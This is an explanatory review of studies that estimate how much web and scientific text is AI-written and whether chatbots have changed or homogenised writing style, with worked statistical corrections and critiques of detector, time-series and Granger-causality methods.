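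### Correcting for the detector's mistakes

Open Pangram flagged about 1% of pages in the 2021 and 2022 snapshots as AI-written. Hardly anyone was publishing chatbot text then, so nearly all of these flags must be false positives. The detector presumably makes such errors on later snapshots too.

Epidemiologists have the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Let *f* be the share of pages flagged, *e* the false-positive rate, *s* the detector's sensitivity (the share of AI pages it catches) and *β* the true prevalence. The flagged pages consist of AI pages caught and human pages flagged by mistake, so

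*f* = *sβ* + *e*(1 − *β*), which gives *β* = (*f* − *e*)/(*s* − *e*)

With *f* at 10% and *e* at 1%, a detector that caught every AI page would imply a prevalence of 9.1%. One that caught 72% would imply 12.7%. That second sensitivity comes from Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, who tested the same detector on a standard set of machine-written English texts. They used a different cut-off score, so the number is only a guide. The table applies the correction to Pew's figures for four types of web address, with early 2021 supplying the false-positive rate:

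| Domain | Flagged, early 2021 | Flagged, 2026 | Corrected, if the detector catches all AI pages | Corrected, if it catches 72% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| .com | 1.1% | 9.4% | 8.4% | 11.6% |
| .org | 0.8% | 4.6% | 3.8% | 5.3% |
| .edu | 0.6% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| .gov | 0.4% | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.5% |

The correction makes little difference for .com pages, but about half of the .gov pages flagged in 2026 may be false positives. Only five of the 669 .gov pages in the 2026 sample were above the threshold, which is too few to show that AI text had become more common there.

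Visokay and colleagues applied a fuller version of this correction to 5.1 million pages in all languages, from January 2019 to August 2026. They measured false positives for each kind of page on 30 snapshots from before 2022, and sensitivity on collections of known AI text. They assumed that the early flags were mistakes, and a check with Pangram 4, a separate commercial detector, supported this. Pangram 4 flagged only 2 of 20,100 early pages, and neither was among the 1,593 that Open Pangram had flagged.

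Their estimate for August 2026 was about 24% of all pages and 33% of English-only pages. The English-only figure is more than three times Pew's 10% from a month earlier. Missed AI pages probably don't explain the whole difference, because Pew's procedure would have to catch fewer than 30% of AI pages to flag only 10% of pages when the true share was 33%.

The two teams also prepared the text differently. Visokay's team extracted each page's main text and dropped pages where it was shorter than 500 characters. Pew used the whole body text, which can include menus and footers. Both teams used Open Pangram, but its false-positive rate on early English pages was 4.5% with Visokay's settings and about 1% with Pew's, so Visokay's settings flag pages more readily. It isn't clear how much each difference contributes, but scoring the same pages both ways would help to find out.

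Visokay and colleagues give a 95% interval of 22.9 to 24.4% for all pages, but this looks too narrow. Open Pangram caught between 66% and 100% of the English AI text in their test collections. With a false-positive rate of 4.5%, the same flagged share would imply a prevalence about 55% higher if the detector caught 66% of AI text than if it caught all of it. For other languages, it caught only 36% of the AI text in the one collection available, so their estimate of 17% for pages without English is even less reliable.

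The ranking of domains by their share of AI text is more reliable than the estimated percentages. Visokay's team also found AI text most common on .com pages (29.5%), followed by .org (14.6%), then .edu and .gov (about 6% each).

Neither study measures what people read. Visokay's team estimated that 27.5% of pages on the least-linked sites contained AI text, compared with 11.6% on the most-linked ones, such as Wikimedia and Harvard. People probably spend more time on well-linked sites, so they may read less AI text than a count of pages suggests. But these counts also leave out conversations with chatbots. About half of American adults use chatbots, and 24% do so daily, according to Bestvater and colleagues.

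### Could direct use explain the new style?

Pew also counted writing habits associated with chatbots, only on pages dated after ChatGPT's release. Between early 2023 and 2026, em dashes roughly doubled and Oxford commas (the comma before "and" in a list) rose by 63%. Use of a set of 27 words and phrases that chatbots favour also more than doubled. Comparisons of the form "it's not just X, it's Y" nearly tripled, though they remained rare.

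Could all of this come from pages that chatbots wrote or edited, with human writers changing nothing? Assume that human pages kept the early-2023 rates and that AI pages now make up 35% of the total. For em dashes, the human pages would contribute 0.65 × 5.8, or about 3.8 per 10,000 words. To reach the observed 11.2, the AI pages would need about 21. The last column gives the rate that AI pages would need for each habit:

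| Uses per 10,000 words | Early 2023 | Late 2023 | 2026 | Needed on AI pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Em dash | 5.8 | 4.2 | 11.2 | 21 |
| Oxford comma | 34.0 | 42.6 | 55.5 | 95 |
| Chatbot-associated vocabulary | 11.9 | 21.4 | 26.0 | 52 |
| "Not just X, it's Y" | 0.9 | 1.9 | 2.4 | 5 |

Chatbots can easily reach a rate of 21 em dashes per 10,000 words. One OpenAI model in *The Last Fingerprint* used 140. The other habits would need to be three to six times as common on AI pages as on human ones, which is plausible for habits that chatbots are known to overdo. So direct use of chatbots could account for the whole increase. Human writers may also have changed, because a lower rate on AI pages and some change on human pages would give the same totals.

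The first column, for early 2023, probably rests on a small and unusual sample, because few pages have dates and those dated after ChatGPT's release could be at most a few months old. If the comparison starts half a year later, in late 2023, the "not just X" pattern rose by 26% by 2026, compared with 171% from early 2023, and the vocabulary rose by 21%, compared with 118%. Only the em dash still rose sharply, by 166%, and most of that rise came after the end of 2024.

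Use of the vocabulary also rose at an odd time. It nearly doubled during 2023, when the detector was still flagging fewer than 3% of .com pages, then changed little while the flagged share more than tripled. This could be because the mix of dated pages changed or because newer chatbots use different words more often. Either way, these figures are weak evidence for any claim about how people write.

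### Where each method fails

If a mixture model's sample of chatbot text is unrealistic, collecting more papers won't correct its estimate and will only make the wrong answer look more precise. Detectors also learn from examples of AI text, so they can make mistakes when authors use new models or ask for different kinds of help. Results also depend on what counts as AI text. In Visokay and colleagues' tests, Open Pangram flagged 94% of texts that people had written together with a language model, while another detector, Binoculars, flagged 34%. The two performed about equally on fully machine-written English.

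A false-positive rate measured on one kind of text may not hold for another. Li and colleagues set a threshold meant to flag 1% of human texts, but it flagged 5.5% of those with no more than 192 words. Visokay's team also aimed for 1%, but Open Pangram flagged 28.5% of early web pages that mixed English with another language. These errors clustered within sites, which suggests that page templates triggered them. A mixture model avoids such errors on single documents but still has an overall bias, as the estimates of 2.4 to 3.4% for November 2022 show.

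Adding a second detector helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Pew compared Open Pangram with the commercial Pangram 3.3 on 62,370 pages, and the two agreed on 96% of them. Agreement would be high even by chance, because people wrote most of the pages. Two detectors that each flagged a random 5% of pages would agree on 90.5%. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement, was 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement. The two detectors also come from the same company, so they may make similar mistakes. Visokay and colleagues found that a later commercial version missed 36% of the AI texts that Open Pangram missed, but only 4% of those Open Pangram caught.

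Mixture models and detectors also share a weakness with excess-word counts. They all use writing from before ChatGPT as the baseline for human prose, so internalisation, where people pick up a chatbot's style in their own writing, looks the same as direct use. Discarding the flagged pages and studying the rest doesn't solve this, because the detector removes pages by the people whose own writing changed most and leaves in the AI pages it missed.

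## Whether scientific prose has changed beyond a few words

Counts of excess words show that scientists' vocabulary shifted after ChatGPT's release, but not whether other features of their prose changed, such as sentence structure or the number of different words they use. Two studies from late 2026 looked for wider changes and came to different conclusions. *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era* (Hubarava and Ineichen, 2026) tracked preprint abstracts month by month and reported changes in word length, readability and sentence structure. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) tracked full papers year by year and concluded that, apart from the frequency of some words, most earlier trends had continued.

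### Monthly trends in abstracts

Hubarava and Ineichen collected 638,937 abstracts in four groups. Three came from arXiv and began in January 2015: artificial intelligence, quantitative biology and statistics. The fourth came from medRxiv, a similar site for medicine, and began in June 2019. All four ran to April 2026. For each of 76 features, the researchers averaged every month's abstracts and fitted an interrupted time series, a regression that tests whether a series changes level or slope at a known date:

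*y*ₜ = *β*₀ + *β*₁*t* + *β*₂*I*ₜ + *β*₃*T*ₜ + *ε*ₜ

Here *y*ₜ is the feature's average in month *t*, and *ε*ₜ is the part of it that the fitted line doesn't explain. The other terms are:

- *β*₀, the level at the start of the series
- *β*₁, the monthly trend before ChatGPT
- *β*₂, any sudden jump in November 2022 (*I*ₜ is 0 before that month and 1 from then on)
- *β*₃, the change in the monthly trend (*T*ₜ is 0 before ChatGPT and then counts the months since)

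Suppose a word's frequency rose by 0.01 per thousand words each month until ChatGPT's release, jumped by 0.1, and then rose by 0.03 a month. Then *β*₁ is 0.01, *β*₂ is 0.1 and *β*₃ is 0.02. After a year, the word would be 0.1 + 12 × 0.02 = 0.34 per thousand above its old trend.

The main results concern *β*₃. To compare features with different units, the researchers converted it to a yearly figure and divided by the standard deviation of the feature's monthly averages before ChatGPT. In the example, the yearly figure is 0.24, so a standard deviation of 0.3 would give a standardised slope change of 0.8. All the changes in this table are statistically significant:

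| Standardised slope change per year | AI | Quantitative biology | Statistics | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Across" | +6.10 | +3.88 | +3.88 | +3.10 |
| Em dashes | +2.35 | +1.45 | +1.46 | +2.84 |
| Syllables per word | +4.15 | +3.78 | +2.75 | +1.24 |
| Flesch Reading Ease | −3.50 | −3.41 | −2.56 | −0.87 |
| Maximum sentence-tree depth | −2.13 | −1.31 | −1.69 | −1.88 |

Flesch Reading Ease scores text by the length of its words and sentences, and a lower score means harder text. The related Flesch–Kincaid grade estimates the years of American schooling a reader needs. Its trend steepened by 0.54 grades a year in AI abstracts and 0.17 in medical ones. Over the three and a half years to April 2026, the steepening in AI abstracts adds up to nearly two grades above the earlier trend.

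Longer words account for about 82% of the change in AI abstracts. The formula multiplies syllables per word by 11.8, so this is roughly 0.13 extra syllables per word by April 2026, or one extra syllable in every eight words. All six readability scores in the study depend on how long or difficult the words are, so their agreement is closer to one piece of evidence than six. The average word could have become longer just because authors or their chatbots replaced short words with longer synonyms, such as "use" with "utilize".

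The change in sentence structure is harder to explain by vocabulary alone. A sentence tree links each word to the word it depends on, and its depth is the number of words in the longest chain. In "we measured the accuracy of the model", the longest chain is "measured", "accuracy", "of", "model", "the", so the depth is five. "We measured model accuracy" has a depth of three. Abstracts seem to have moved towards the shorter kind of phrase. The words "the" and "a" inside prepositional phrases, like the second "the" in the longer example, fell from 40.6 to 24.5 per thousand words in AI abstracts and from 33.4 to 22.1 in medical abstracts.

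Geng, Dong and Poibeau (2026), in *Beyond Via*, found something similar with a simpler method. "The" and "of" have become less frequent in arXiv abstracts. When the researchers had a range of language models rewrite 2,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT, most of the models also used these words less than the human authors had. Chatbot editing is therefore a plausible cause of the more compact phrasing.

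Hubarava and Ineichen tested whether November 2022 was the turning point by repeating the analysis for five features with false dates, in January of each year from 2018 to 2021. The true date gave the largest slope change in 19 of 20 comparisons, but the false dates also gave sizeable ones. For "across" in AI abstracts, the estimates were 2.98 for 2018, 4.80 for 2021 and 6.10 for the true date. The prose may already have been changing faster before ChatGPT. The result could also be an artefact if the refitted models included the later months, because a line that can bend only in 2018 will pick up part of a bend that came in 2022. Repeating the test on only the months before November 2022 would distinguish between the two explanations.

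The medical results are the least secure. Their baseline is only 41 months long and falls mostly within the pandemic. The average readability of medical abstracts in 2023 and 2024 was also about what the old trend predicted, even though the slope had changed.

### Words that rise and then fall

This test misses the rise of "delve", which is the best-known result in the field. The word's slope change was negative in all four groups and never significant, because its use rose and then fell. Suppose a word appears in 2 of every 10,000 abstracts each year until 2022, and then in 10, 20 and 10 over the next three years. A straight line through those three years is flat, like the line through the earlier years, so the slope change is zero even though the word was on average almost seven times as common as before.

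Hubarava and Ineichen therefore also measured each feature's average excess over its old trend in 2023 and 2024. By this measure, "delve" was 12.9 standard deviations above its trend in AI abstracts and 12.2 in medical ones. The slope for em dashes rose in all four groups, but they had no significant excess in 2023–2024, so most of their increase must have come later. Most of the increase also came later in the dated web pages that Pew Research Center examined.

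*Human-LLM Coevolution* (Geng and Trotta, 2025) counted words in 1.29 million arXiv abstracts from 2018 to 2024. In March and April 2024, researchers publicly named "intricate", "realm", "pivotal" and several other words as signs of ChatGPT. These words, along with "delve", began to appear less often that April. "Significant" and "additionally", which ChatGPT also favours, continued to become more common. Geng and Trotta suggest that these two words are too ordinary to arouse suspicion, and that the paper naming them had fewer readers. They conclude that many authors still used chatbots but removed the notorious words.

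Others had attributed the fall to GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. Geng and Trotta reply that the fall began before the release, and that a new model would have taken longer to affect published abstracts. This is a good argument against GPT-4o as the initial cause, but it does little to explain why the fall continued. Geng and colleagues later found that newer models had themselves largely stopped using "delve" and "intricate". They also found that "together" became rarer in abstracts and then rebounded, which matches the difference in how often older and newer models use it. Authors had no obvious reason to avoid "together" and then return to it, so changes in the models can evidently produce such swings even when writers aren't deliberately avoiding a word.

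Many words besides the famous examples have risen and then fallen in use. *LLM Detection as an Intervention* (Jagadeesan, Hashimoto and Kleinberg, 2026) examined the 100 words whose frequency changed most in computer science abstracts in each of nine three-year windows. Far more style words rose and then fell in 2022–2025 than in any earlier window, while the number of topic words that did so changed much less. The researchers note that their counts can't distinguish the effect of authors avoiding certain words from the effect of changes in the models.

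### Yearly trends in full papers

Bekkerman and colleagues analysed about 2.5 million full papers from 2015 to 2025 in computer science, mathematics, physics, health sciences and life sciences. They started with the 20,000 most common English words and merged forms such as "delves" and "delving", which left 14,484. For each word, they fitted a line to its yearly frequency and let the line bend in 2022. They found that:

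- 796 words surged, including "underscore", "emphasize" and "exhibit"
- 71 rose and then dropped, including "delve", "realm" and "intricate"
- 199 declined, including "good", "show", "happen" and "bigger"

The 1,066 affected words make up 7.4% of the common words tested. The researchers call this vocabulary "negligibly small" because their papers contain tens of millions of different words, but most of the distinct strings in such a collection are rare names, misprints and bits of formulas. The affected words' share of the running text is a better guide to what readers notice. In the arXiv papers, the 20 leading surge words rose from 0.24% of the words in abstracts in 2015 to 0.55% in 2025. On average, a 200-word abstract would contain about one of them in 2025, compared with about one in every two abstracts in 2015.

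To measure lexical diversity, the researchers calculated the share of different words in a sliding 50-word window across each paper and averaged the results. They found no significant change in its trend after 2022 in any of the five disciplines. The density of scientific terms kept rising in all five, though the rise slowed in physics. In computer science, the share of papers that followed a standard five-section order grew from 25% to 55% over the decade, a trend that began long before ChatGPT.

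Most trends continued, but 15 of the paper's 45 tests show a significant break. The tests cover nine measures of vocabulary, topics, length, references, tables and figures in each of the five disciplines. For example, the number of different words in a computer science paper had been growing by 52 a year, and after 2022 it grew by 96 a year. Some breaks probably have nothing to do with chatbots. Physics papers had been getting longer by about 300 words a year and then stopped growing, which the researchers attribute to a correction after rapid growth during the pandemic.

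### A loss of diversity that came from publishers

One of the breaks looked alarming. If researchers rely on the same few chatbots for ideas, their papers might converge on the same topics. Bekkerman and colleagues tested this with the Jensen–Shannon distance, which compares how often each word or term occurs in two papers. If *P* and *Q* are the two papers' term frequencies as shares of the total, and *M* is the average of *P* and *Q*, the distance is

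√[½ Σ *P* log₂(*P*/*M*) + ½ Σ *Q* log₂(*Q*/*M*)]

The researchers defined topic diversity as the average distance between randomly chosen pairs of papers from the same year. The distance is 0 for two papers that use the same terms in the same proportions and 1 for two papers with no terms in common.

Diversity among health science papers, measured by comparing their words, had been falling by 0.0012 a year, and after 2022 it fell by 0.0050 a year. In the life sciences, the annual decline grew from 0.0013 to 0.0057. Both changes were significant and coincided with the arrival of chatbots.

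The researchers then found that many of the terms the papers shared came from publishers' standard text, such as "creative commons", "conflict of interest" and "data curation". Biomedical journals had been standardising their statements on licences, funding and authors' contributions, so a paper on asthma and a paper on malaria could look more alike without any change in the research. Kobak and colleagues had removed such notices from the abstracts they studied for the same reason.

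When Bekkerman and colleagues removed 105 boilerplate phrases from their comparison of scientific terms, most of the apparent decline disappeared. The remaining changes of slope were not significant in either field. The list of phrases may have been somewhat too broad, because it includes "study design" and "statistical analysis", which can be part of the research itself. The researchers acknowledge that it may also have missed some boilerplate. Topic diversity did fall in computer science, but it had been falling since 2015 as the field converged on machine learning, and the fall slowed slightly after 2022.

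### Why the two studies disagree

The new vocabulary has spread in full papers as well as in abstracts. Bekkerman and colleagues found that the surge words were about twice as frequent in abstracts as in the body of a paper, but grew almost equally fast in both, by 128% and 131% between 2015 and 2025. *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?* reports that "underscores" went from 0.8% to 22.8% of papers from the publisher MDPI between 2021 and 2025, while "thus" and "moreover" became less common. *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2025) shows that the marker words increasingly occur together. In 2024, 59% of biomedical papers containing "delve" also contained "underscore".

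Nobody knows whether abstracts are typical of whole papers in their sentence structure, and a result for one part of a paper is a weak guide to the rest. Hubarava and Ineichen also analysed titles and found that, depending on the field, only 51 to 74% of features changed in the same direction as in abstracts. Em dashes, for instance, became more common in abstracts but less common in titles.

The choice of features matters more. Bekkerman and colleagues didn't measure word length or sentence trees, and Hubarava and Ineichen didn't measure lexical diversity, so both sets of results can be true. For example, "we use a simple method to show" and "we utilize a straightforward approach to demonstrate" each have seven different words, so their lexical diversity is the same, but the second has 14 syllables instead of nine.

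The studies also differ in what they treat as a large change. Hubarava and Ineichen compare each change with earlier variation in monthly averages. An average over hundreds or thousands of abstracts varies little from month to month, so a modest change can amount to several standard deviations. For the Flesch–Kincaid grade in AI abstracts, one standard deviation was about 0.16 of a school grade. Bekkerman and colleagues put more weight on absolute size. They describe a yearly change of 0.06% in average topic distance as "substantively imperceptible", even though it is highly statistically significant in an analysis of millions of pairs.

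### Whether eleven yearly points are enough

Bekkerman and colleagues had only eleven yearly data points, three of them after 2022. Because they tested five disciplines, they also required a *p*-value below 0.01. With so little data and such a strict threshold, their test might detect only a large break.

In computer science, the test could have missed a very large change in the trend in lexical diversity. The measure rose by 0.0039 a year before 2023 and by 0.0063 a year afterwards. The 99% confidence interval for the change in slope runs from −0.0042 to +0.0091, which is consistent with the earlier growth having stopped or more than tripled. The slope would have had to change by about 0.0067, or 1.7 times the earlier slope, to reach significance. In physics, the estimated slope more than quadrupled, but the change was still not significant at the 1% level (*p* = 0.013).

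Lexical diversity rose in all five estimates, and the increases for mathematics and physics narrowly missed statistical significance. The lack of a significant break is therefore poor evidence that nothing changed, although there is no sign here of the poorer vocabulary that some people feared.

The same data are more informative about the absolute size of any change. Multiplying the computer science interval by three years and by the 50 words in the window shows that, by 2025, diversity could have been anywhere from 0.6 different words per 50 below its old trend to 1.4 above it. Eleven data points are enough to rule out a dramatic change in the level of diversity, but not a moderate break in its trend.

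A test that fails to find a change doesn't establish that the change is small, and Bekkerman and colleagues addressed this directly for topic diversity. They used a non-inferiority test, a one-sided relative of the equivalence test, which asks whether the data can exclude a decline larger than some chosen margin. The margin here is the extra loss of diversity by 2025, beyond what the trend before 2023 predicted:

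| Discipline | Estimated departure from trend by 2025 | Largest extra loss the data can't exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science | +0.0022 | none |
| Mathematics | +0.0012 | none |
| Physics | +0.0005 | 0.0006 |
| Health sciences | −0.0014 | 0.0030 |
| Life sciences | −0.0011 | 0.0044 |

The test shows that topic diversity in computer science and mathematics did not fall faster than before. For the life sciences, the test is inconclusive because it does not rule out an extra loss of 0.0044 in three years. That would be about ten times the loss expected from the earlier trend over the same period, and more than a quarter of the decline in computer science over the whole decade.

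The health sciences result depends heavily on 2025. With that year included, the evidence favours a faster decline by about seven to one, and without it there is hardly any evidence either way. The researchers say their tests "bound a faster decline rather than rule it out". They ran no such test for lexical diversity, where the intervals are also wide.

Monthly data show the timing of changes better than yearly data. Hubarava and Ineichen had 42 months of data after ChatGPT's release, enough to show that "delve" peaked early and em dashes rose late. Neighbouring months tend to resemble each other, so 42 monthly points hold less than 14 times as much information as three yearly ones. The researchers widened their margins of error to allow for this.

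### Separating topic from style

Even a clear break in a trend may reflect a change in what scientists write about. Hubarava and Ineichen checked this by repeating their analysis within groups of abstracts on similar topics, and found much the same changes in many of the groups. But topics also shift within such groups. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, Miletić and Falk (2026) held the topic constant more directly.

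They compared 20,259 computational linguistics papers from 2020–2022 with 17,501 from mid-2023 to the end of 2024. They also had GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, improve 3,000 passages from the older papers. The prompts were ones that colleagues and students used for their own writing. As in Liang and colleagues' study, the rewrites keep the subject of the originals, so comparing the two isolates differences in style.

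In the real papers, 13% of the shared vocabulary changed significantly in frequency. Miletić and Falk then checked which of the biggest changes also appeared in the rewrites. The noun "prompt" rose from 169 to 910 uses per million words in the papers, but it wasn't among the words GPT-3.5 added most, and its rise reflects a new research topic. "Enhance" rose from 127 to 403 per million in the papers and from 198 to 1,306 in the rewritten passages. The words that changed in both comparisons were almost all general ones like "enhance", "utilize" and "comprehensive". One phrase that became more common, about data that could "name or uniquely identify" people, probably came from a conference checklist and is another case of standard text being mistaken for a change in writing.

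The overlap is strong evidence that chatbots contributed to the change in style, whether by editing the papers or by influencing their authors. But the effect on any given passage was modest. A statistical model using 24 features of style told later passages from earlier ones with a score of 0.65, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The two comparisons also disagreed on some features. Common function words, for example, became more frequent in the later papers, but GPT-3.5 had used fewer of them. So something else, perhaps newer models or ordinary shifts in the field, must have caused part of the change.

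Miletić and Falk found lower lexical diversity in the later papers and in the rewrites, though not on every measure. This conflicts with Bekkerman and colleagues, who found that diversity was flat or rising, but the two teams used different formulas, and Miletić and Falk studied only one field.

Twenty researchers in the field also compared 200 original passages with the rewritten versions and, on average, found the rewrites clearer and more exciting. The readability formulas treat longer words as harder to read, but other improvements evidently outweighed any added difficulty for these readers. Readers outside the field might not agree.

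## Whether writing styles are becoming more alike

If chatbots polish everyone's writing in the same way, different people's texts may become more alike, which researchers call homogenisation. Averages can fail to show this, so researchers usually measure variance, the average squared distance from the mean.

Suppose five students' sentences average 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 words, respectively. The mean is 20 and the variance is (100 + 25 + 0 + 25 + 100)/5 = 50. A year later their averages are 18, 19, 20, 21 and 22. The mean is still 20, but the variance has fallen to 2. If every student had instead added five words to each sentence, the mean would have risen to 25 and the variance would have stayed at 50.

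When only some people use a chatbot, variance can rise before it falls. Suppose unaided texts have a mean of 20 and a variance of 50, while chatbot-edited texts have a mean of 30 and a variance of 2. If a chatbot has edited a share *β* of the collection, the overall variance is

(1 − *β*) × 50 + *β* × 2 + *β*(1 − *β*) × (30 − 20)²

The last term comes from the gap between the two groups. The variance rises to 56.4 when *β* is 0.2, is still 51 when *β* is 0.5, and falls to 27.6 when *β* is 0.8. A study that finds no fall in variance during the early years of chatbots is therefore weak evidence against homogenisation.

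### Variance before and after ChatGPT's release

*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026) tracked variance in three collections of writing, all starting in January 2018. Two ran to November 2024: 318,490 stories from a Reddit creative writing forum, and 80,238 arXiv abstracts on computational linguistics and computer vision. The third, 379,583 articles from the American local news network Patch, ended in November 2023.

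The researchers scored each text on five features. Four concern vocabulary, such as the share of different words and the number of words that occur only once. The fifth is the average distance between grammatically linked words. They calculated the variance of each feature across each month's texts, averaged the five variances, and fitted an interrupted time series like Hubarava and Ineichen's. Asterisks mark significant results:

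| Collection | Slope before release | Jump at release | Change in slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | −0.0008* | −0.04 | −0.0014* |
| Patch | +0.0003* | −1.41* | −0.0022* |
| Reddit | −0.0002 | +0.42 | −0.0021* |

Variance started to fall, or fell faster, in all three collections, though the change was only just significant for Patch (*p* = 0.049). Variance among arXiv abstracts was already falling, and then fell almost three times as fast.

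Only Patch had a significant immediate drop in variability. Scimex's press summary, *Chatbots are making our writing more similar* (2026), reports that ChatGPT's arrival "coincided with a sharp drop in variability", but the estimate for Reddit was an increase. Even the drop at Patch is hard to attribute to chatbots, because few contributors could have adopted ChatGPT within weeks. With only a year of data after ChatGPT's arrival, the regression can't easily distinguish an instant drop from one a few months later. A change in Patch's contributors or formatting could also produce a similar drop.

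The paper describes time as measured in months, but its margins of error suggest that the slopes are per day. If so, and if the researchers standardised the variance as they did for their graphs, the variance ended about one standard deviation below its earlier trend for arXiv and Reddit, and about two below for Patch.

Text length could also explain part of the fall. Longer texts repeat more words, so a smaller share of their words are distinct. If a forum's stories became more similar in length, the variance of that share would shrink even if nobody's style had changed.

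### Whether chatbot use predicts the fall

Sourati and colleagues also estimated the monthly share of AI-written texts with the detector Binoculars, and tested whether this share predicted variance. They used a test of Granger causality, named after the economist Clive Granger. If *y* is variance and *x* is the AI share, the test starts from a forecast based on the previous *p* months:

*y*ₜ = *a* + *b*₁*y*ₜ₋₁ + … + *b*ₚ*y*ₜ₋ₚ + *c*₁*x*ₜ₋₁ + … + *c*ₚ*x*ₜ₋ₚ + *e*ₜ

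It then compares this with a forecast that leaves out all the *x* terms. If the *x* terms reduce the error by more than chance would, *x* "Granger-causes" *y*.

A Granger causality test checks whether one thing helps predict another. A falling barometer helps forecast a storm, so barometer readings would Granger-cause storms without causing them. *Re-examining Granger Causality with Causal Bayesian Networks and Reichenbachs Principles* (2025) notes that Granger himself acknowledged that the test doesn't reveal true causal structure, and that hidden common causes can make its results misleading. For example, newcomers to a Reddit forum might use chatbots more and also write more similar stories even when they work without a chatbot.

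The test doesn't show the direction of an effect either. It would give an equally significant result if more AI use predicted higher variance. *Granger causal inference for climate change attribution* (2024) explains that the test also misses effects that occur within a single time step. This is a serious problem here, because a story that a chatbot wrote in August changes August's variance. A delayed effect would have to come from something slower, such as people imitating what they read.

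AI use significantly predicted variance for arXiv, with five monthly lags (*p* = 0.036), and for Reddit, with 20 (*p* = 0.002), but not for Patch. The arXiv result would not be significant after a standard correction for testing three collections. Sourati and colleagues suggest that the longer lag on Reddit reflects slower adoption of AI there, but the predictor, *x*, already measures adoption. A model with 20 lags also includes every delay from one month to 20, so the Reddit result doesn't imply that the effect took 20 months.

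The Reddit result looks stronger, but the model behind it has many coefficients for such a small dataset. The researchers had 83 months of data, which gave 82 month-to-month changes. Each forecast needs 20 earlier values, so only 62 changes could be forecast. The full model has 41 coefficients: 20 for past variance, 20 for past AI use and a constant. That leaves 62 − 41 = 21 residual degrees of freedom, roughly the number of data points beyond the minimum needed to fit the model.

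Without the AI terms, the model would have 41 more observations than coefficients. Adding 20 columns of random numbers would therefore remove, on average, 20/41 of the remaining squared error, or about half. The real AI figures removed 78%. This is less impressive than it would be if the researchers had settled on 20 lags beforehand, because they chose from 1 to 24 lags using the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra coefficients. Bruns and Stern (2015) explain in *Meta-Granger Causality Testing* that this criterion tends to choose too many lags in small samples, and that the surplus lags produce false findings of Granger causality. The true chance of a false positive is probably higher than 0.002, but working out how much higher would require simulating the whole procedure.

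The data also contain little information about long delays. Before ChatGPT's release, the "AI share" must have been almost entirely detector errors. Only 24 of the 62 forecasts are for months after the release, and only the last four could show an effect of chatbot use 20 months earlier.

A second, more flexible test with a built-in limit on complexity also gave significant results for arXiv and Reddit. The number of coefficients is therefore less of a concern, but this test used the same 20 lags. A placebo test would help. It would shuffle the AI shares, choose the lags again, and measure how often a result this strong appears.

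### What happens when a chatbot rewrites everything

An experiment avoids the problem of hidden causes. Sourati and colleagues had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro rewrite 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 arXiv abstracts written before ChatGPT's release, using prompts such as "Rephrase the following text". They report that rewriting reduced the variance of a combined complexity score by 21 to 50%. For example, when Llama rephrased the Reddit stories, variance fell from 0.0091 to 0.0045.

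The effect was less consistent than that range suggests. Gemini's rephrasing of the Reddit stories lowered variance by only 16%, which wasn't significant. When Llama corrected the syntax and grammar of arXiv abstracts, variance rose by 23%. Results also varied across four further collections. Variance fell sharply for speeches in Congress, hardly changed when GPT-3.5 rephrased students' essays, and rose when the model put Facebook posts into plain language.

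A chatbot's rewriting often makes texts more alike, though the result depends on the model, the request and the kind of text. The experiment also assumes that every author accepts a complete rewrite. Real collections mix edited and unedited texts, so their variance may fall less or even rise.

Some of what rewriting removes is information about the author. The team trained classifiers to guess authors' traits from their original texts, and then applied them to the rewritten versions. The scores below are F1, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect:

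| Trait | Random guessing | Original texts | Rewritten texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age group | 0.244 | 0.351 | 0.260 |
| Political party | 0.490 | 0.664 | 0.591 |
| Gender | 0.495 | 0.694 | 0.623 |
| Personality | 0.514 | 0.658 | 0.602 |
| Moral values | 0.521 | 0.640 | 0.578 |
| Empathy | 0.541 | 0.657 | 0.603 |

Rewriting removed 85% of the classifiers' advantage over guessing when predicting age, and 36 to 52% when predicting the other traits. The errors were also systematic. For example, the classifiers more often mistook Republicans for Democrats after rewriting.

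Some of the lost accuracy might be recoverable, because a classifier trained on rewritten texts could learn to use whatever clues remain. Sourati and colleagues checked directly whether known links between words and traits survived rewriting. They describe several as erased, but the evidence is mixed. The correlation between extraversion and pronouns fell only slightly, from 0.064 to 0.055, though it was no longer statistically significant. The difference between men and women in their use of negative emotion words shrank considerably, from 0.25 to 0.09 standard deviations.

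### Whether the meaning survives

To check whether rewriting preserved meaning, Sourati and colleagues used embeddings, lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that texts with similar content get similar lists. They compared each original with its rewrite by cosine similarity, where 1 means the two lists point in exactly the same direction. The score was above 0.95 in 87% of cases. Four of the researchers also read 20 pairs of Reddit texts and rated nearly all the pairs very similar.

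Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, agree that chatbots make writing more alike but dispute that meaning survives the chatbots' revisions. They took 86 essays about self-driving cars that students wrote in 2021, each with an expert's feedback and the student's revision. They had three newer models revise the first drafts with the same feedback. The students' revisions moved the essays' embeddings short distances in various directions, while the models' revisions moved them further and in a common direction. This happened even when the researchers asked for only minimal edits or grammar corrections.

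One student wrote that the perks of self-driving cars didn't outweigh the cons, so perhaps America wasn't ready for them. Asked to fix the grammar, Anthropic's Claude Haiku reversed the student's comparison, writing that the drawbacks didn't outweigh the benefits, but still concluded that America wasn't ready.

Embeddings can support both teams' conclusions, since every essay could keep a similarity of 0.95 to its original while all of them move slightly in the same direction. Neither result shows whether meaning changed, because embeddings also reflect style, and two essays on the same subject can score as similar while reaching opposite conclusions. The self-driving example is better evidence because it shows that a chatbot can reverse a claim during a small edit, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

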